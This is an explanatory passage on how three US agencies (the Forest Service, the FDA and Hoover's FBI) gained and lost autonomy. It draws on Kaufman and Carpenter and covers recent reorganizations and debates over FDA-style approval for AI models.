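Kaufman thought that rangers mostly obeyed because they agreed. The agency hired young men who already wanted a forester's life and had learned similar methods in school. Training, promotion from within and transfers strengthened their loyalty, since after several postings a ranger's closest ties were to the service. Kaufman called the result voluntary conformity. He also warned that staff who all think alike may fail to notice that the world has changed.

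Much of this system went back to the agency's early decades. Forest Service manuals from before 1930 already had sections on diaries, transfers, ranger meetings and reading courses. But Kaufman studied only five rangers and had no similar agency without these devices for comparison, so he could not show which of them were effective. He also did his research at an easier time for the service, before environmental groups began to challenge its foresters in court.

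Fleischman (2017), in *Questioning Kaufman*, points out that few researchers have tried to validate Kaufman's claims. The existing restudies disagree. Ben Twight and colleagues surveyed district rangers in the 1980s and found that they still held similar values and remained committed to the agency's traditional goals. They concluded that the transfer and promotion system was keeping out people who sympathized with environmental groups. In the same decade, Connie Bullis and Phillip Tompkins used interviews and questionnaires and found that staff identified with the service less than in Kaufman's day and that managers relied more on formal rules. In 1991, Terence Tipple and Douglas Wellman described a move from homogeneity to diversity. The findings may be compatible, since rangers could have kept the old values while the specialists around them did not. Twight's team measured attitudes and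 inferred from them how rangers would decide, which is weaker evidence than the decisions themselves.

### Fire

In August 1910, seven months after Pinchot left, fires burned about three million acres in Idaho, Montana and Washington and killed at least 85 people, most of them firefighters. William Greeley, who ran the district at the centre of the disaster, and his deputy Ferdinand Silcox both later became chief. They concluded that the agency had to put out every fire quickly. In 1935 Silcox made this a national rule, requiring crews to control each fire by 10 a.m. the day after it was reported.

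The agency kept its policy of suppressing all fires even after its own researchers had found reasons to change it. By the 1930s scientists in the South had evidence that regular light burning helped longleaf pine regenerate and prevented worse fires. In 1962 the political scientist Ashley Schiff showed how the agency's leaders had delayed and softened such findings. The agency did not allow planned burning in southern national forests until 1943 and kept the ten o'clock rule until 1978.

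The Forest Service's decades of fire suppression are strong evidence of a persistent culture, but that culture came only partly from Pinchot. Although he wanted fires controlled, he had also published an article in 1899 on how fire shapes forests. The fire disaster of 1910 and the men who had lived through it made suppression much more rigid, a change closer to a refounding of the agency than to a legacy of its founding. Funding also encouraged suppression. From 1908 Congress let the agency spend what it needed on emergency fires and repaid it afterwards, so a supervisor saved no money by letting a fire burn. As a rough comparison, the National Park Service also fought fires for decades, although its founding law required it to leave the parks "unimpaired". However, it changed its policy in 1968, ten years before the Forest Service did.

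### Timber, new laws and new professions

Pinchot's doctrine of use does not fully explain the agency's later devotion to logging. The agency sold little timber in its first forty years, partly because private companies did not want the competition. Sales grew when demand for housing rose after the Second World War, and annual harvests increased from little more than one billion board feet in 1939 to about nine billion in 1960. The doctrine made foresters willing to sell, and counties, which received a quarter of the revenue, pressed them to sell more, but neither would have had much effect without the market.

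Congress then rewrote the agency's mandate. The Multiple-Use Sustained-Yield Act of 1960 listed recreation and wildlife alongside timber, grazing and water as purposes of the national forests, but did not rank them, so foresters could carry on much as before. The Wilderness Act of 1964 closed some areas to logging. The National Environmental Policy Act, in force from 1970, required federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major projects before approving them, and the Endangered Species Act of 1973 protected listed species regardless of how much that reduced logging.

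The next change came from the founding statute. In 1975 a federal appeals court ruled on clear-cutting, the practice of felling every tree on a site, in the Monongahela National Forest in West Virginia. The judges read the 1897 act literally and held that the agency could sell only dead, mature or large trees that officials had marked individually. Foresters had ignored this clause for decades and it had not shaped their culture, but it was still law, and enforcing it threatened timber sales across the country. Congress replaced it with the National Forest Management Act of 1976, which permitted clear-cutting within limits and required detailed plans, public participation and attention to species diversity.

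These laws changed who worked for the agency. As the Forest History Society (2018) recounts, planning teams had to add scientists who were not foresters, and women, whom the agency had confined to offices or unpaid support since 1905, fought for and won field posts. Black, Native American and Hispanic employees soon followed them into field and management positions. In 1993 Jack Ward Thomas became the first wildlife biologist to serve as chief. By then a federal judge had used the 1976 act to block timber sales in the habitat of the northern spotted owl. Harvests fell from more than 12 billion board feet a year in the late 1980s to around two billion in the early 2000s. The culture inherited from Pinchot did not prevent this decline. The new specialists probably contributed to it, but because the judge also intervened, it is impossible to tell how much the agency would have changed on its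 own.

### The reorganization of 2025 and 2026

The career system lasted longer than the timber programme. In February 2025 President Donald Trump chose Tom Schultz as chief. Schultz, a timber company executive who had managed state lands in Montana and Idaho, was only the third chief from outside the agency, according to Utah Public Radio's *Amid reorganization, the U.S. Forest Service has a new chief* (2026).

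Schultz set out to dismantle the structure that Pinchot had begun in 1908. The March 2026 plan, which followed an outline from the previous year, would close all nine regional offices, appoint 15 state directors and move the headquarters from Washington to Salt Lake City. KUNC's *Forest Service plans to move D.C. headquarters to Salt Lake City* (2026) reports that 82 per cent of some 14,000 public comments on the outline were negative. Officials argued that leaders should be closer to the land they manage. Kevin Hood, a former employee who now heads an advocacy group, told OPB in an interview for *US Forest Service releases long-awaited restructuring plan* (2026) that he was worried because the chief had described the state directors as responsive to state governors, although the forests belong to the whole country. Kaufman had described the same local pressure on rangers, and the new posts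 would expose officials several levels higher to it.

The agency has also lost 16 per cent of its workforce since Trump's second term began, shrinking from more than 39,000 people to 33,000, according to AP's *Agriculture secretary says agency is “full-bore ahead” on Forest Service reorganization*. Trump wants to give its firefighting role to a new Wildland Fire Service, which would take away the work that has most defined it since 1910.

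Because officials had created the regional offices, later officials could try to abolish them. Congress's control of money has been the obstacle. On 13 October 2026 Judge Vince Chhabria temporarily halted the relocations and office closures. KSL's *Judge temporarily blocks federal plan to relocate US Forest Service to Utah* quotes his finding that Congress "did not contemplate" the department using its funds this way and had been working to restrict such moves. By then the department had cut its list of research sites to close from 57 to 23.

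Schultz unexpectedly resigned on 3 December. His successor, Jacque Buchanan, has spent three decades in the agency and once ran the Bridger-Teton National Forest in Wyoming. In Montana Free Press's *Jacque Buchanan named new USFS chief after Schultz abruptly resigns* (2026), former chief Dale Bosworth said that an outsider can make the organization think differently but may put party loyalty before the land. When Buchanan took over, the government's appeal was still pending and the judge's order was due to run until 11 December.

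## The FDA and its power to keep drugs off the market

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which medicines companies may sell in the United States. Its most important power, to keep drugs off the market, came from later laws rather than from its founding statute or first leader. The founding law of 1906 let officials act against a dangerous drug only after it had gone on sale. In 1938 Congress let them block unsafe drugs before sale, and in 1962 it required companies to prove that their drugs worked. Before each of these laws, officials had been asking for the new power or already using something close to it.

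### Wiley and the law of 1906

Harvey Wiley became chief chemist of the Department of Agriculture in 1883 and spent two decades testing food for adulteration. From 1902 he fed borax, formaldehyde and other preservatives to young volunteers, whom newspapers called the "Poison Squad", and recorded their symptoms. The experiments were crude, but they made him famous, and he used the attention to campaign with women's clubs, doctors and state food officials for a national law.

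The Pure Food and Drugs Act of 1906 banned adulterated and mislabelled products from interstate trade. Medicine makers had to disclose certain ingredients on the label, including alcohol, morphine and cocaine. But a company could sell a new medicine without asking permission. Wiley's bureau had to find offending products on the market and then persuade prosecutors to go to court.

Magazine articles about people whom patent medicines had killed or addicted built support for this law, and Upton Sinclair's novel about meatpacking, *The Jungle*, then helped persuade Congress to pass it. No single disaster led to it, but one had led to a stricter law in 1902, after contaminated diphtheria antitoxin killed 13 children in St Louis. The 1902 law required makers of vaccines and antitoxins to hold a licence, and it put the government's public health laboratory in charge of licensing instead of Wiley.

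Wiley had less freedom than Pinchot in the same department. His superiors set up a board of outside scientists that overruled him on preservatives, and in 1911 the Supreme Court held that the act did not cover false claims that a medicine could cure a disease. He resigned in 1912. His main legacy was probably his staff. Walter Campbell, one of his first inspectors, ran the department's food and drug enforcement for most of the years from 1921 to 1944. The department moved this work into a separate agency in 1927 and named it the FDA in 1930.

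### The elixir deaths and the law of 1938

Campbell's officials began pressing for a stronger law in 1933. They assembled an exhibit of products they could not keep off the market, including an eyelash dye that had blinded a woman, but four years later Congress still had not passed the bill.

In the summer of 1937 a chemist at the S.E. Massengill company made a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a drug for streptococcal infections, by dissolving it in diethylene glycol, a poison used as antifreeze. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for regulating AI, recounts that the company checked the flavour, appearance and fragrance but not the toxicity. More than 100 people died, many of them children. The FDA sent out nearly all its inspectors and chemists to recover the remaining 234 gallons. They could seize it only because the company had called it an "elixir", which implied that it contained alcohol,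 and the product would have been legal if the label had said "solution".

The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938 required companies to submit evidence that a new drug was safe before selling it. If officials raised no objection within 60 days, the company could normally start selling the drug. Congress had a bill ready because of the long campaign, and added the check before sale because of the deaths. Carpenter calls such events "policy tragedies". Jotwell's review of his book on the FDA notes that in his account they shaped the agency's reputation as well as its statutes.

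Officials soon went beyond the text of the new law. They ruled that companies could sell some drugs only by prescription, a restriction that Congress did not write into the law until 1951. The law mentioned only safety, but officials also began to judge whether drugs worked, because they could hardly call a toxic drug safe without knowing how much it helped patients.

### Kelsey and the law of 1962

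In September 1960 the Merrell company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. The application went to Frances Kelsey, a doctor and pharmacologist who had joined the FDA the month before. As a graduate student in Chicago, she had worked in the laboratory that studied the toxicity of Elixir Sulfanilamide.

Kelsey and her colleagues, a chemist and another pharmacologist, found the safety data inadequate. Each time she declared the application incomplete, the 60-day review period started again. Early in 1961 she read a letter in a British medical journal that linked the drug to nerve damage, and she asked Merrell whether it could also harm a fetus. The company complained to her superiors, who supported her. In November a German doctor connected thalidomide to severe limb defects in newborns, and Merrell withdrew its application the following March. The drug harmed about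 10,000 babies worldwide. According to *Certified Safe*, 17 of them were born in the United States, where Merrell had given doctors samples to try on patients.

Senator Estes Kefauver had been holding hearings on drug prices and marketing since 1959, but his bill was close to failing when the *Washington Post* published Kelsey's story in July 1962. By October both houses had passed a revised version without a dissenting vote. Companies now had to provide "substantial evidence" of effectiveness from well-controlled studies. The FDA had to actively approve every new drug, so companies could no longer sell one just because officials had missed a deadline. The law also tightened control of trials on patients, for which the agency had proposed its own rules in August.

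Kelsey had blocked thalidomide on safety grounds, using the powers of 1938, so the rule on effectiveness did not fix the problem that had alarmed the public. The rule came from Kefauver's hearings and reviewers' existing practice, and the thalidomide scandal gave it enough votes to pass. In Carpenter's account, Kelsey's caution was less exceptional than the newspapers made it seem, because medical officers had been growing more demanding throughout the 1950s. This makes it harder to credit the FDA's power to heroic founders alone, although a less stubborn reviewer might well have let the review deadline pass.

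### Carpenter's theory of reputation

Carpenter's *Reputation and Power* (2010) extends his earlier theory of bureaucratic autonomy to the FDA. Its central claim is that the agency's power depends on its reputation as well as its statutes. Carpenter divides reputation into four sides, which *Drug Kingpin*, in Issues in Science and Technology, presents as questions. The performative side concerns whether the agency gets its decisions right, and the technical side whether it has the knowledge and methods to do so. The procedural side concerns whether it follows the steps that law and science prescribe. The moral side covers compassion for the people a decision affects and freedom from improper influence. These sides can conflict, since an official who lets dying patients take an untested drug may look humane to their families but careless to scientists.

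A good reputation supports three forms of power, which Carpenter described in an interview for Pharmaceutical Executive's *Science and Politics at the FDA* (2010). Directive power is the ability to give companies orders, such as to open a factory to inspectors. Gatekeeping power comes from the veto over new drugs. Much of its effect is invisible, because companies abandon compounds in mid-trial when they expect the FDA to reject them. Conceptual power is the ability to shape a field's vocabulary and methods. For example, FDA officials helped establish the three-phase sequence of clinical trials, in which researchers test a drug on progressively larger groups, and regulators around the world copied it.

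The theory also explains why officials tend to fear a wrong approval more than a delay. When an approved drug injures people, the victims can be identified, and journalists and congressional committees can trace the decision to particular officials. A patient who dies while a useful drug is under review usually doesn't know that the drug exists. Officials can also end a delay whenever they like, but withdrawing an approved drug means admitting a mistake in public.

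This imbalance weakens when the patients waiting for drugs become visible. In October 1988, AIDS activists surrounded the FDA's headquarters to demand faster access to experimental drugs, and the agency loosened its rules for life-threatening diseases. In a 2002 study, Carpenter found that the FDA approved drugs faster when the patients' organizations were richer and the disease received more press coverage. He argues that regulatory capture cannot explain most of the agency's history, because drug companies and the American Medical Association strongly opposed many of its new powers.

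One weakness of the theory is that reputation can explain caution in one case and speed in the next. Carpenter advises researchers to "look at the audience, and look at the threats", but this helps only if they can identify both before seeing what the agency did. Maor (2016), in *Missing Areas in the Bureaucratic Reputation Framework*, adds that scholars have paid little attention to how audiences come to share a view of an agency.

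### What the 1962 law cost

In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman published the best-known estimate of the harm from delay. Using data from before the law, chiefly on the size of the drug market, he estimated that without it companies would have introduced about 41 drugs with new active ingredients a year between 1963 and 1971, rather than the 16 or so they did. He then used sales to estimate what patients would have gained from the missing drugs, and subtracted the money they saved by no longer buying ineffective ones. The net loss was roughly equivalent to a 5 to 10 per cent tax on drug purchases.

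Critics disputed both parts of Peltzman's calculation. In a 1975 comment, Thomas McGuire, Richard Nelson and Thomas Spavins challenged his method of inferring a drug's value from its sales. His prediction of 41 new drugs a year also assumes that little else changed after 1962, but introductions had been falling since the end of the 1950s. In 1978, Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas compared the United States with Britain, which in the 1960s did not yet require the same proof of effectiveness. Between the early and late 1960s, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and about threefold in Britain. Their results suggest that regulation caused a substantial part of the American decline, but not all of it.

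Carpenter's history also weakens Peltzman's design, because if reviewers were already demanding evidence of effectiveness in the 1950s, the years before 1962 don't show what an unregulated market would have produced. The 1962 law also led the FDA to re-examine drugs that had entered the market since 1938, and it eventually judged about 1,050 of some 3,400 products ineffective. Carpenter suggests that strict testing makes doctors and patients trust new medicines more, a benefit Peltzman's sales figures could not isolate. The law almost certainly delayed or prevented some useful drugs, but Peltzman's figure is too uncertain to show whether the law did more harm than good.

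### Fees and deadlines

By the early 1990s companies and patients had grown impatient with slow reviews. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge companies fees to pay for more reviewers, and in return the agency promised to meet deadlines. KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* reports that average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001. By 2008 the goal was to decide 90 per cent of standard applications within 10 months, and fees covered about half of the $680 million the agency spent on reviewing new drugs.

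In a study published in March 2008, Carpenter and two colleagues tested whether the deadlines affected safety by comparing drugs the FDA had approved shortly before a deadline with drugs it had approved at other times. They counted a drug as having a safety problem if it later left the market or received a "black box" warning, the most serious kind on a label. This happened to 14 per cent of the drugs approved shortly before a deadline and 3 per cent of the others.

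The FDA then found errors in their data. Carpenter published a correction in July, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*. He admitted omitting four or five warnings but said that others were missing from the agency's records. The new rates were 15 per cent of 88 drugs approved near deadlines and 5 per cent of 226 others. These are about 13 and 11 drugs, so reclassifying a few could change the result considerably. The study was also observational, so the pattern could have another cause. Reviewers may need all the available time for the drugs with the most worrying data, which would produce the same pattern even if nobody rushed. In 2012 Carpenter and three co-authors again found more safety problems among drugs approved just before deadlines, and suggested that time pressure was cutting short the last stage of deliberation.

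The fees have also affected the agency's moral reputation, because companies now pay for the office that judges their products. Carpenter told Pharmaceutical Executive that he favoured keeping the money but calling it a tax and no longer tying it to the agency's performance.

### The upheaval of 2025 and 2026

Early in 2025 the Trump administration's cost-cutting programme removed about 3,500 of the FDA's staff. The agency's leadership then became very unstable. Janet Woodcock had run its drug centre for more than 13 years, but BioWorld's *Høeg appointment as acting CDER director tied to vaccine strategy?* reports that five people ran it in 2025 alone. One of them, George Tidmarsh, resigned during an investigation into whether he had used his regulatory authority to pursue a personal vendetta, according to Fierce Biotech's *FDA names Tracy Beth Høeg, fresh from vaccine safety probe*. His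 successor, the respected cancer specialist Richard Pazdur, filed for retirement within weeks.

The agency's reputation for sound procedure suffered badly. BioSpace's *CBER, CDER directors work to right the ship* reports that Commissioner Marty Makary and Vinay Prasad, who ran the centre for vaccines and biological products, announced policies in journal editorials and on social media instead of publishing drafts for comment. Several companies said the agency had reversed its earlier guidance to them. After both men left in the spring of 2026, the FDA approved a Moderna flu vaccine that Prasad had refused to consider in February, and a melanoma treatment that it had rejected twice under him. New data may partly explain these reversals, but companies had reason to conclude that approval depended on who was in charge.

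Other episodes raised concerns about political influence. Makary told CBS News that tobacco companies had used their government connections to press him to approve fruit-flavoured vapes, and that he had refused (*Trump administration names Dr. Sara Brenner, an RFK Jr. ally*). Boston 25 News' *FDA fills four senior roles* reports that the agency has cleared new e-cigarettes and nicotine pouches since he left. Democrats in Congress and outside lawyers also questioned a programme that speeds up decisions on drugs the administration favours.

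Investors regained confidence in the FDA faster than its staff did. By October 2026 analysts at the bank Jefferies thought decisions were generally arriving on time and causing less controversy. But by the end of September the drug centre had gained a net 10 employees and the biological products centre had lost 36, and one employee told the news site STAT that morale was at an all-time low. An FDA spokesperson said it was strong. On 30 November the administration named Sara Brenner as acting commissioner, after withdrawing its nominee for the permanent post. Senator Bill Cassidy had warned that a series of temporary heads would probably be more open to influence from the health secretary.

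Companies still cannot sell a new drug without the FDA's approval, because that power rests on statute and does not disappear when experts leave. A former FDA employee, writing in Asterisk about rereading Carpenter's book after the cuts, quotes former commissioner Robert Califf as saying that "the FDA as we've known it is finished", but that claim is too strong so far. The FDA's conceptual power may be more vulnerable, since foreign regulators and scientists follow its methods by choice.

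### Would the model work for AI?

The FDA has become a common model for proposals to regulate advanced AI. In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Carpenter and Carson Ezell argued that a simple copy of drug approval would suit AI poorly. A drug has a fixed composition, while developers can modify an AI model or build it into many other systems after release. Regulators also know much less about what harms to expect from AI, and those harms may spread well beyond its users. Carpenter and Ezell did not rule out approval, but thought governments should first learn from other kinds of regulation and develop better tests.

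*Certified Safe*, which cites their paper, is more optimistic. It proposes that companies get permission before training any model above a high threshold of computing power, then agree with a regulator on the experiments the model must pass before release. The proposal follows aircraft certification more closely than drug approval. It argues that the work is manageable because few models would cross the threshold, but concedes that regulators would still need a complete list of safety requirements and reliable experiments to test each requirement.

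AI Now Institute's *What can we learn from the FDA model for AI regulation?* (2024) calls the idea of an FDA for AI "a blunt metaphor" and finds more value in the way drug approval forces companies to produce information. It notes that experts disagree about what effectiveness would mean for AI. In a longer report, the AI Now Institute (2024) also warns against copying the FDA's reliance on company fees.

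Sources also disagree about whether requiring approval for AI would be constitutional. Out of Control's *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* argues that requiring approval for tools that generate speech looks like censorship in advance, and favors voluntary testing. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) argues that a formal approval process would give developers enough legal safeguards even if the First Amendment protects their models.

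In May 2026, the White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett said that officials were considering a process to release AI models only after companies had proved them safe, "just like an FDA drug", according to Bloomberg Government's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026). The order that President Trump signed in June was narrower and did not compel companies to share information about their models, according to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026). But Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, an essay by a former White House staff member, argues that the order created a licensing system in practice. The administration had revoked public access to Anthropic's model Fable, and OpenAI appeared to be restricting its own new model at the government's request. Since nobody had published a standard, the essay predicted that officials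 would refuse every request for a general release. Carpenter's theory leads to the same prediction, because officials risk little blame for refusing and no rule requires them to approve. An analysis from the Cato Institute, which is usually sceptical of regulation, complained that this informal vetting lacked even the due process of an established approval system.

AI executives have since proposed alternatives. TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wants an industry-funded standards body under government oversight, with voluntary reviews that could become compulsory later. Dario Amodei of Anthropic prefers a federal agency with legal power to block unsafe models, like the one that certifies aircraft. *He Helped Create Modern AI* (Shibu, 2026) reports that the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton called for an FDA-style system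 in October 2026. When Congress gave the FDA its veto in 1938, the agency had been inspecting products for three decades, and a simple animal test could have shown that the elixir was poisonous. An AI regulator with the same veto would have to start using it while researchers were still working out which tests to trust.

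## Hoover's FBI

The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) investigates federal crimes, terrorism and foreign espionage in the United States. It was nearly sixteen years old and already had a reputation for breaking the law when J. Edgar Hoover took over in 1924. He ran it until his death in 1972, so people often treat him as its founder. His appointment refounded the bureau through an attorney general's decision, without a new statute. Congress has never passed a comprehensive charter setting out the bureau's purpose and limits.

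### A bureau without a charter

In the early 1900s the Department of Justice borrowed many of its detectives from the Treasury's Secret Service. Some of these men had investigated members of Congress in the Oregon land-fraud scandal. In May 1908 Congress banned this borrowing. Members said they feared a federal secret police, while President Theodore Roosevelt accused them of fearing investigation. Smithsonian Magazine's *Has the FBI Ever Been Divorced From Politics?* points out that the ban had the opposite effect, because Attorney General Charles Bonaparte responded that summer by creating his own permanent force of 34 agents.

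Some members of Congress wanted safeguards. Representative Swagar Sherley said he knew of many governments that had perished through spying and none that had perished for lack of a secret service. Bonaparte assured the House that the attorney general "knows, or ought to know, at all times what they are doing". Congress imposed no limits and funded the bureau every year.

The bureau's legal authority came from the wording of Justice Department budgets. Since 1871 Congress had let the attorney general spend money on detecting and prosecuting federal crimes. In 1916 it also let him fund "such other investigations" as he might direct into official matters controlled by the Justice or State Department. The Senate Select Committee to Study Governmental Operations' *Supplementary Detailed Staff Reports on Intelligence Activities and the Rights of Americans* (1976) explains that officials wanted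 this clause to let agents investigate German activities that broke no federal law. Hoover later used the clause to justify a much larger programme.

The First World War and the fear of communism that followed gave the bureau more work than its few agents could do. In 1918, 35 of them joined soldiers, police and about 2,000 civilian volunteers in a hunt for draft evaders in New York and New Jersey. They rounded up some 50,000 men, of whom about 1,500 ended up in the army. On one night in January 1920, bureau and immigration agents arrested about 10,000 suspected communists in 33 cities. Many were US citizens or belonged to neither of the two communist parties. These arrests became known as the Palmer raids, after Attorney General A. Mitchell Palmer.

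### The refounding of 1924

Under President Warren Harding, bureau agents collected damaging information about opposition politicians. Harlan Fiske Stone, a former law school dean who became attorney general in April 1924, judged the bureau "lawless". He forced out its director, William Burns, and ordered it to investigate only violations of federal law, under his own direction or that of an assistant attorney general. He also ordered a review of the entire staff and told the bureau to prefer recruits with legal training. In May he made Hoover, who was 29, its acting director.

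According to a much-repeated story, Hoover accepted the job only on the condition that the bureau be "divorced from politics", base appointments on merit and promotions on proven ability, and answer to the attorney general alone. Stone supposedly replied that he would not offer the job on any other terms. The journalist Don Whitehead printed this exchange in *The FBI Story* (1956), an authorized history for which Hoover wrote the foreword. Stone had died ten years earlier, so the story probably comes from Hoover's side, though it may be true. Stone's written orders are better evidence, and they show that he wanted most of these changes himself.

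Hoover was a surprising choice to clean up the bureau. He had led the Justice Department's intelligence division during the Palmer raids, when he argued that letting detainees out on bail to see their lawyers "defeats the ends of justice". He had urged officials to hold people against whom they had no proof, in case evidence turned up. In 1924 he told Roger Baldwin of the American Civil Liberties Union that he had played an "unwilling part" in all this, and Baldwin publicly declared the bureau's "red-hunting" over. Stone thought he could not destroy the old intelligence files without an act of Congress, so the refounded bureau, despite its new rules, kept records that Hoover had helped to compile.

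### How Hoover built control

Hoover began by dismissing agents he considered incompetent or political, and the number of agents fell from 441 to about 340 by the end of the 1920s. He recruited young men with degrees in law or accounting, stopped promoting by seniority and in 1928 started a formal training course. The last female agent left that year, and he hired no more women as agents. He also kept the bureau outside the competitive civil service, so he could dismiss or transfer people with few of the restrictions that other agency heads faced.

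Inspectors from Washington arrived unannounced at field offices to check case files, expenses and results, and a local chief could lose his post over a bad report. The Forest Service also used inspections and transfers to control scattered officers, but it had seven chiefs during the years when Hoover led the bureau. An agent who displeased Hoover therefore had little chance of serving under a more sympathetic director.

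Central files let headquarters compare what agents had learned in different cities. Hoover had worked as a clerk at the Library of Congress, and by 1920 his intelligence division had an index of more than 150,000 cards on radicals, organizations and towns. As director he applied similar methods to the whole bureau. He also kept some sensitive files, including material on politicians, in his own office.

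Other services made local police depend on the bureau. In 1924 it combined two fingerprint collections, totaling about 810,000 records, so that a police department could check whether a suspect had a criminal history elsewhere. It began publishing national crime statistics in 1930, opened a laboratory in 1932 and started a training school for police officers in 1935. These services gave police chiefs practical help and prestige, and many chiefs supported Hoover in return.

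Hoover also worked hard on his public image. His publicity staff supplied stories to friendly reporters, helped with radio programmes and later reviewed the scripts of a television series about the bureau. In 1933 Ray Tucker, who ran a magazine's Washington office, criticised the bureau as Hoover's "personal and political machine". But by the 1940s police, legislators and much of the public regarded it as uniquely competent. In Carpenter's theory, officials gain autonomy through this kind of reputation.

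Fear also protected Hoover. William Sullivan, a former senior aide, recalled that when the bureau learned something embarrassing about a senator, Hoover sent someone to tell the senator about it. Sullivan had fallen out badly with Hoover, who forced him out in 1971, so his account calls for some caution. Still, the files on politicians existed, and legislators could worry about their contents without being threatened. Carpenter's theory explains little of this source of power, which depends on what an agency knows about its audiences rather than what they think of it.

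### From bank robbers to COINTELPRO

Congress expanded the bureau's criminal work in 1934, after a series of kidnappings and bank robberies and the murder of an agent in Kansas City. New laws made it a federal crime to rob a national bank, to kill a federal officer or to cross a state line to avoid prosecution for certain crimes. They also gave agents general authority to carry guns and make arrests. Attorney General Homer Cummings had pushed for these laws, and Hoover's agents became famous by enforcing them. The bureau was renamed the Federal Bureau of Investigation the following year.

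The intelligence programme developed differently. In 1931 Hoover opposed a proposal in Congress to let the bureau investigate communists who had committed no crime. He pointed out that the bureau had "never been established by legislation", and later warned that secret methods would expose it to criticism. In August 1936 President Franklin Roosevelt asked him for "a broad picture" of how communism and fascism might affect the country's economic and political life. Hoover told him that the 1916 budget clause allowed the bureau to investigate this if the State Department requested it. Secretary of State Cordell Hull made the request, and Cummings approved it verbally.

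Hoover then told field offices to collect information "from all possible sources" on anyone advocating the illegal overthrow of the government. Staff sorted it under headings that included the steel industry, newspapers, universities and trade unions. The Senate Select Committee to Study Governmental Operations found no sign that Roosevelt or Cummings had seen the order. In 1938 Hoover advised against asking Congress for a new law, because doing so would draw attention to the programme. Roosevelt approved his plan, with a smaller budget. The president had started the programme, but the FBI's lack of a charter made it much easier for both men to leave Congress out.

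In 1956 Hoover moved from watching political groups to disrupting them. His covert programme, COINTELPRO (short for "counterintelligence program"), first targeted the Communist Party. He later extended it to the Socialist Workers Party, the Ku Klux Klan, Black nationalist and civil rights groups, and opponents of the Vietnam War. Agents sent anonymous letters to break up marriages, spread false rumours that members were informers, and contacted employers to get people fired. A Senate inquiry later found that headquarters had approved 2,370 such actions. Hoover ended the programme in April 1971, a few weeks after burglars stole files from a small FBI office in Pennsylvania and sent them to newspapers.

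Parts of COINTELPRO had political support, and Hoover told some senior officials about its work against communists and the Klan. But he kept much of the program secret, even from attorneys general. That secrecy makes COINTELPRO an awkward example of bureaucratic autonomy, because politicians could hardly decide whether to reverse operations they did not know about.

### Where his autonomy stopped

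Hoover had less success abroad. In 1940 Roosevelt gave him responsibility for intelligence in Latin America, and the FBI sent several hundred undercover agents there during the war. Near the end of the war, he proposed extending this service to the whole world. Hoover's failed bid, which the political scientist Harry Blain examined in a 2021 study, shows the limits of his autonomy well because he seemed to have every advantage: a working foreign service, a celebrated agency and many friends in Congress.

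But the army, the navy, the State Department and William Donovan's wartime spy agency also had claims to foreign intelligence, and Hoover lacked the monopoly of expertise there that he had in fingerprints. President Harry Truman distrusted him too. In a private note in May 1945, Truman wrote that the country wanted "no Gestapo or Secret Police" and that the FBI was "tending in that direction". In January 1946 he created a separate intelligence body, the forerunner of the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), which took over Hoover's Latin American work. When Congress gave the CIA its statute in 1947, it denied the agency police powers and any internal security role. Fear of a secret police, which had not stopped Bonaparte in 1908, helped keep Hoover from combining domestic and foreign intelligence.

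Even at home, Hoover was most independent when presidents wanted what he offered or preferred not to know what he was doing. He could sometimes refuse them, which was easier than taking a new field of work from several rivals. In 1970 he objected to a White House plan for more break-ins and mail opening, and President Richard Nixon withdrew it.

### The limits of the 1970s

Some of Hoover's practices ended soon after he died. Within weeks, his acting successor, L. Patrick Gray, opened the job of agent to women. Other practices lasted until outsiders exposed them. In 1975 and 1976, a Senate committee chaired by Frank Church investigated the intelligence agencies and published details of COINTELPRO and of decades of illegal break-ins and mail opening.

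Congress had already begun to change the director's position in 1968, when it required presidents to appoint future directors with the Senate's consent. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FBI Director Nominations, 1973-2017*, the senators debating this had the approaching end of Hoover's tenure in mind. In 1976 Congress limited directors to a single ten-year term. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Ten-Year Term for FBI Director* (1974), a report on an earlier version that would have allowed a second term, said a fixed term would protect directors from improper pressure by their superiors and stop them from becoming as independent as Hoover. Because ten years is longer than two presidential terms, a director could expect to serve under more than one president.

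The term did not stop a president from dismissing the director. The Senate Judiciary Committee thought the Constitution probably gave presidents that power over an executive officer, and saw no good reason to separate the bureau from the Justice Department. It relied on the Senate to discourage political dismissals, arguing in its report that the chances of confirming a replacement after one would be "remote". The Congressional Research Service's *FBI Directorship History and Congressional Action* (2011) confirms that no statute limits the president's authority to dismiss a director.

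Attorney General Edward Levi issued new rules for the bureau's investigations of domestic groups in March 1976. *Attorney General Levi Issues FBI Domestic Security Investigation Guidelines* (Today in Civil Liberties History) describes them as the first formal guidelines to protect civil liberties in FBI investigations, although Stone had imposed a similar principle in 1924. To open a case, agents needed at least an allegation that a person or group was using or would use violence in breaking federal law for political ends. They could then spend up to 90 days checking only existing records and sources. Recruiting new informants or using electronic surveillance required a full investigation, which agents could open only with "specific and articulable facts" and approval from headquarters or the attorney general.

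The bureau's domestic security investigations fell from 21,414 in July 1973 to 4,868 at the end of March 1976 and 626 that September, according to the Senate Subcommittee on Security and Terrorism's *Impact of Attorney General's Guidelines for Domestic Security Investigations* (1983). There were 102 by February 1978 and 38 by August 1982. The report attributes most of the decline after March 1976 to the Levi guidelines. But more than three-quarters of the total fall came before the guidelines took effect, while Congress was investigating the bureau and its new director, Clarence Kelley, was emphasizing the quality of cases over their number. Kelley's successor, William Webster, added that the bureau had stopped investigating ordinary members of some groups and had moved other cases, such as those on the Communist Party, into foreign counterintelligence, so some of the drop came from reclassification.

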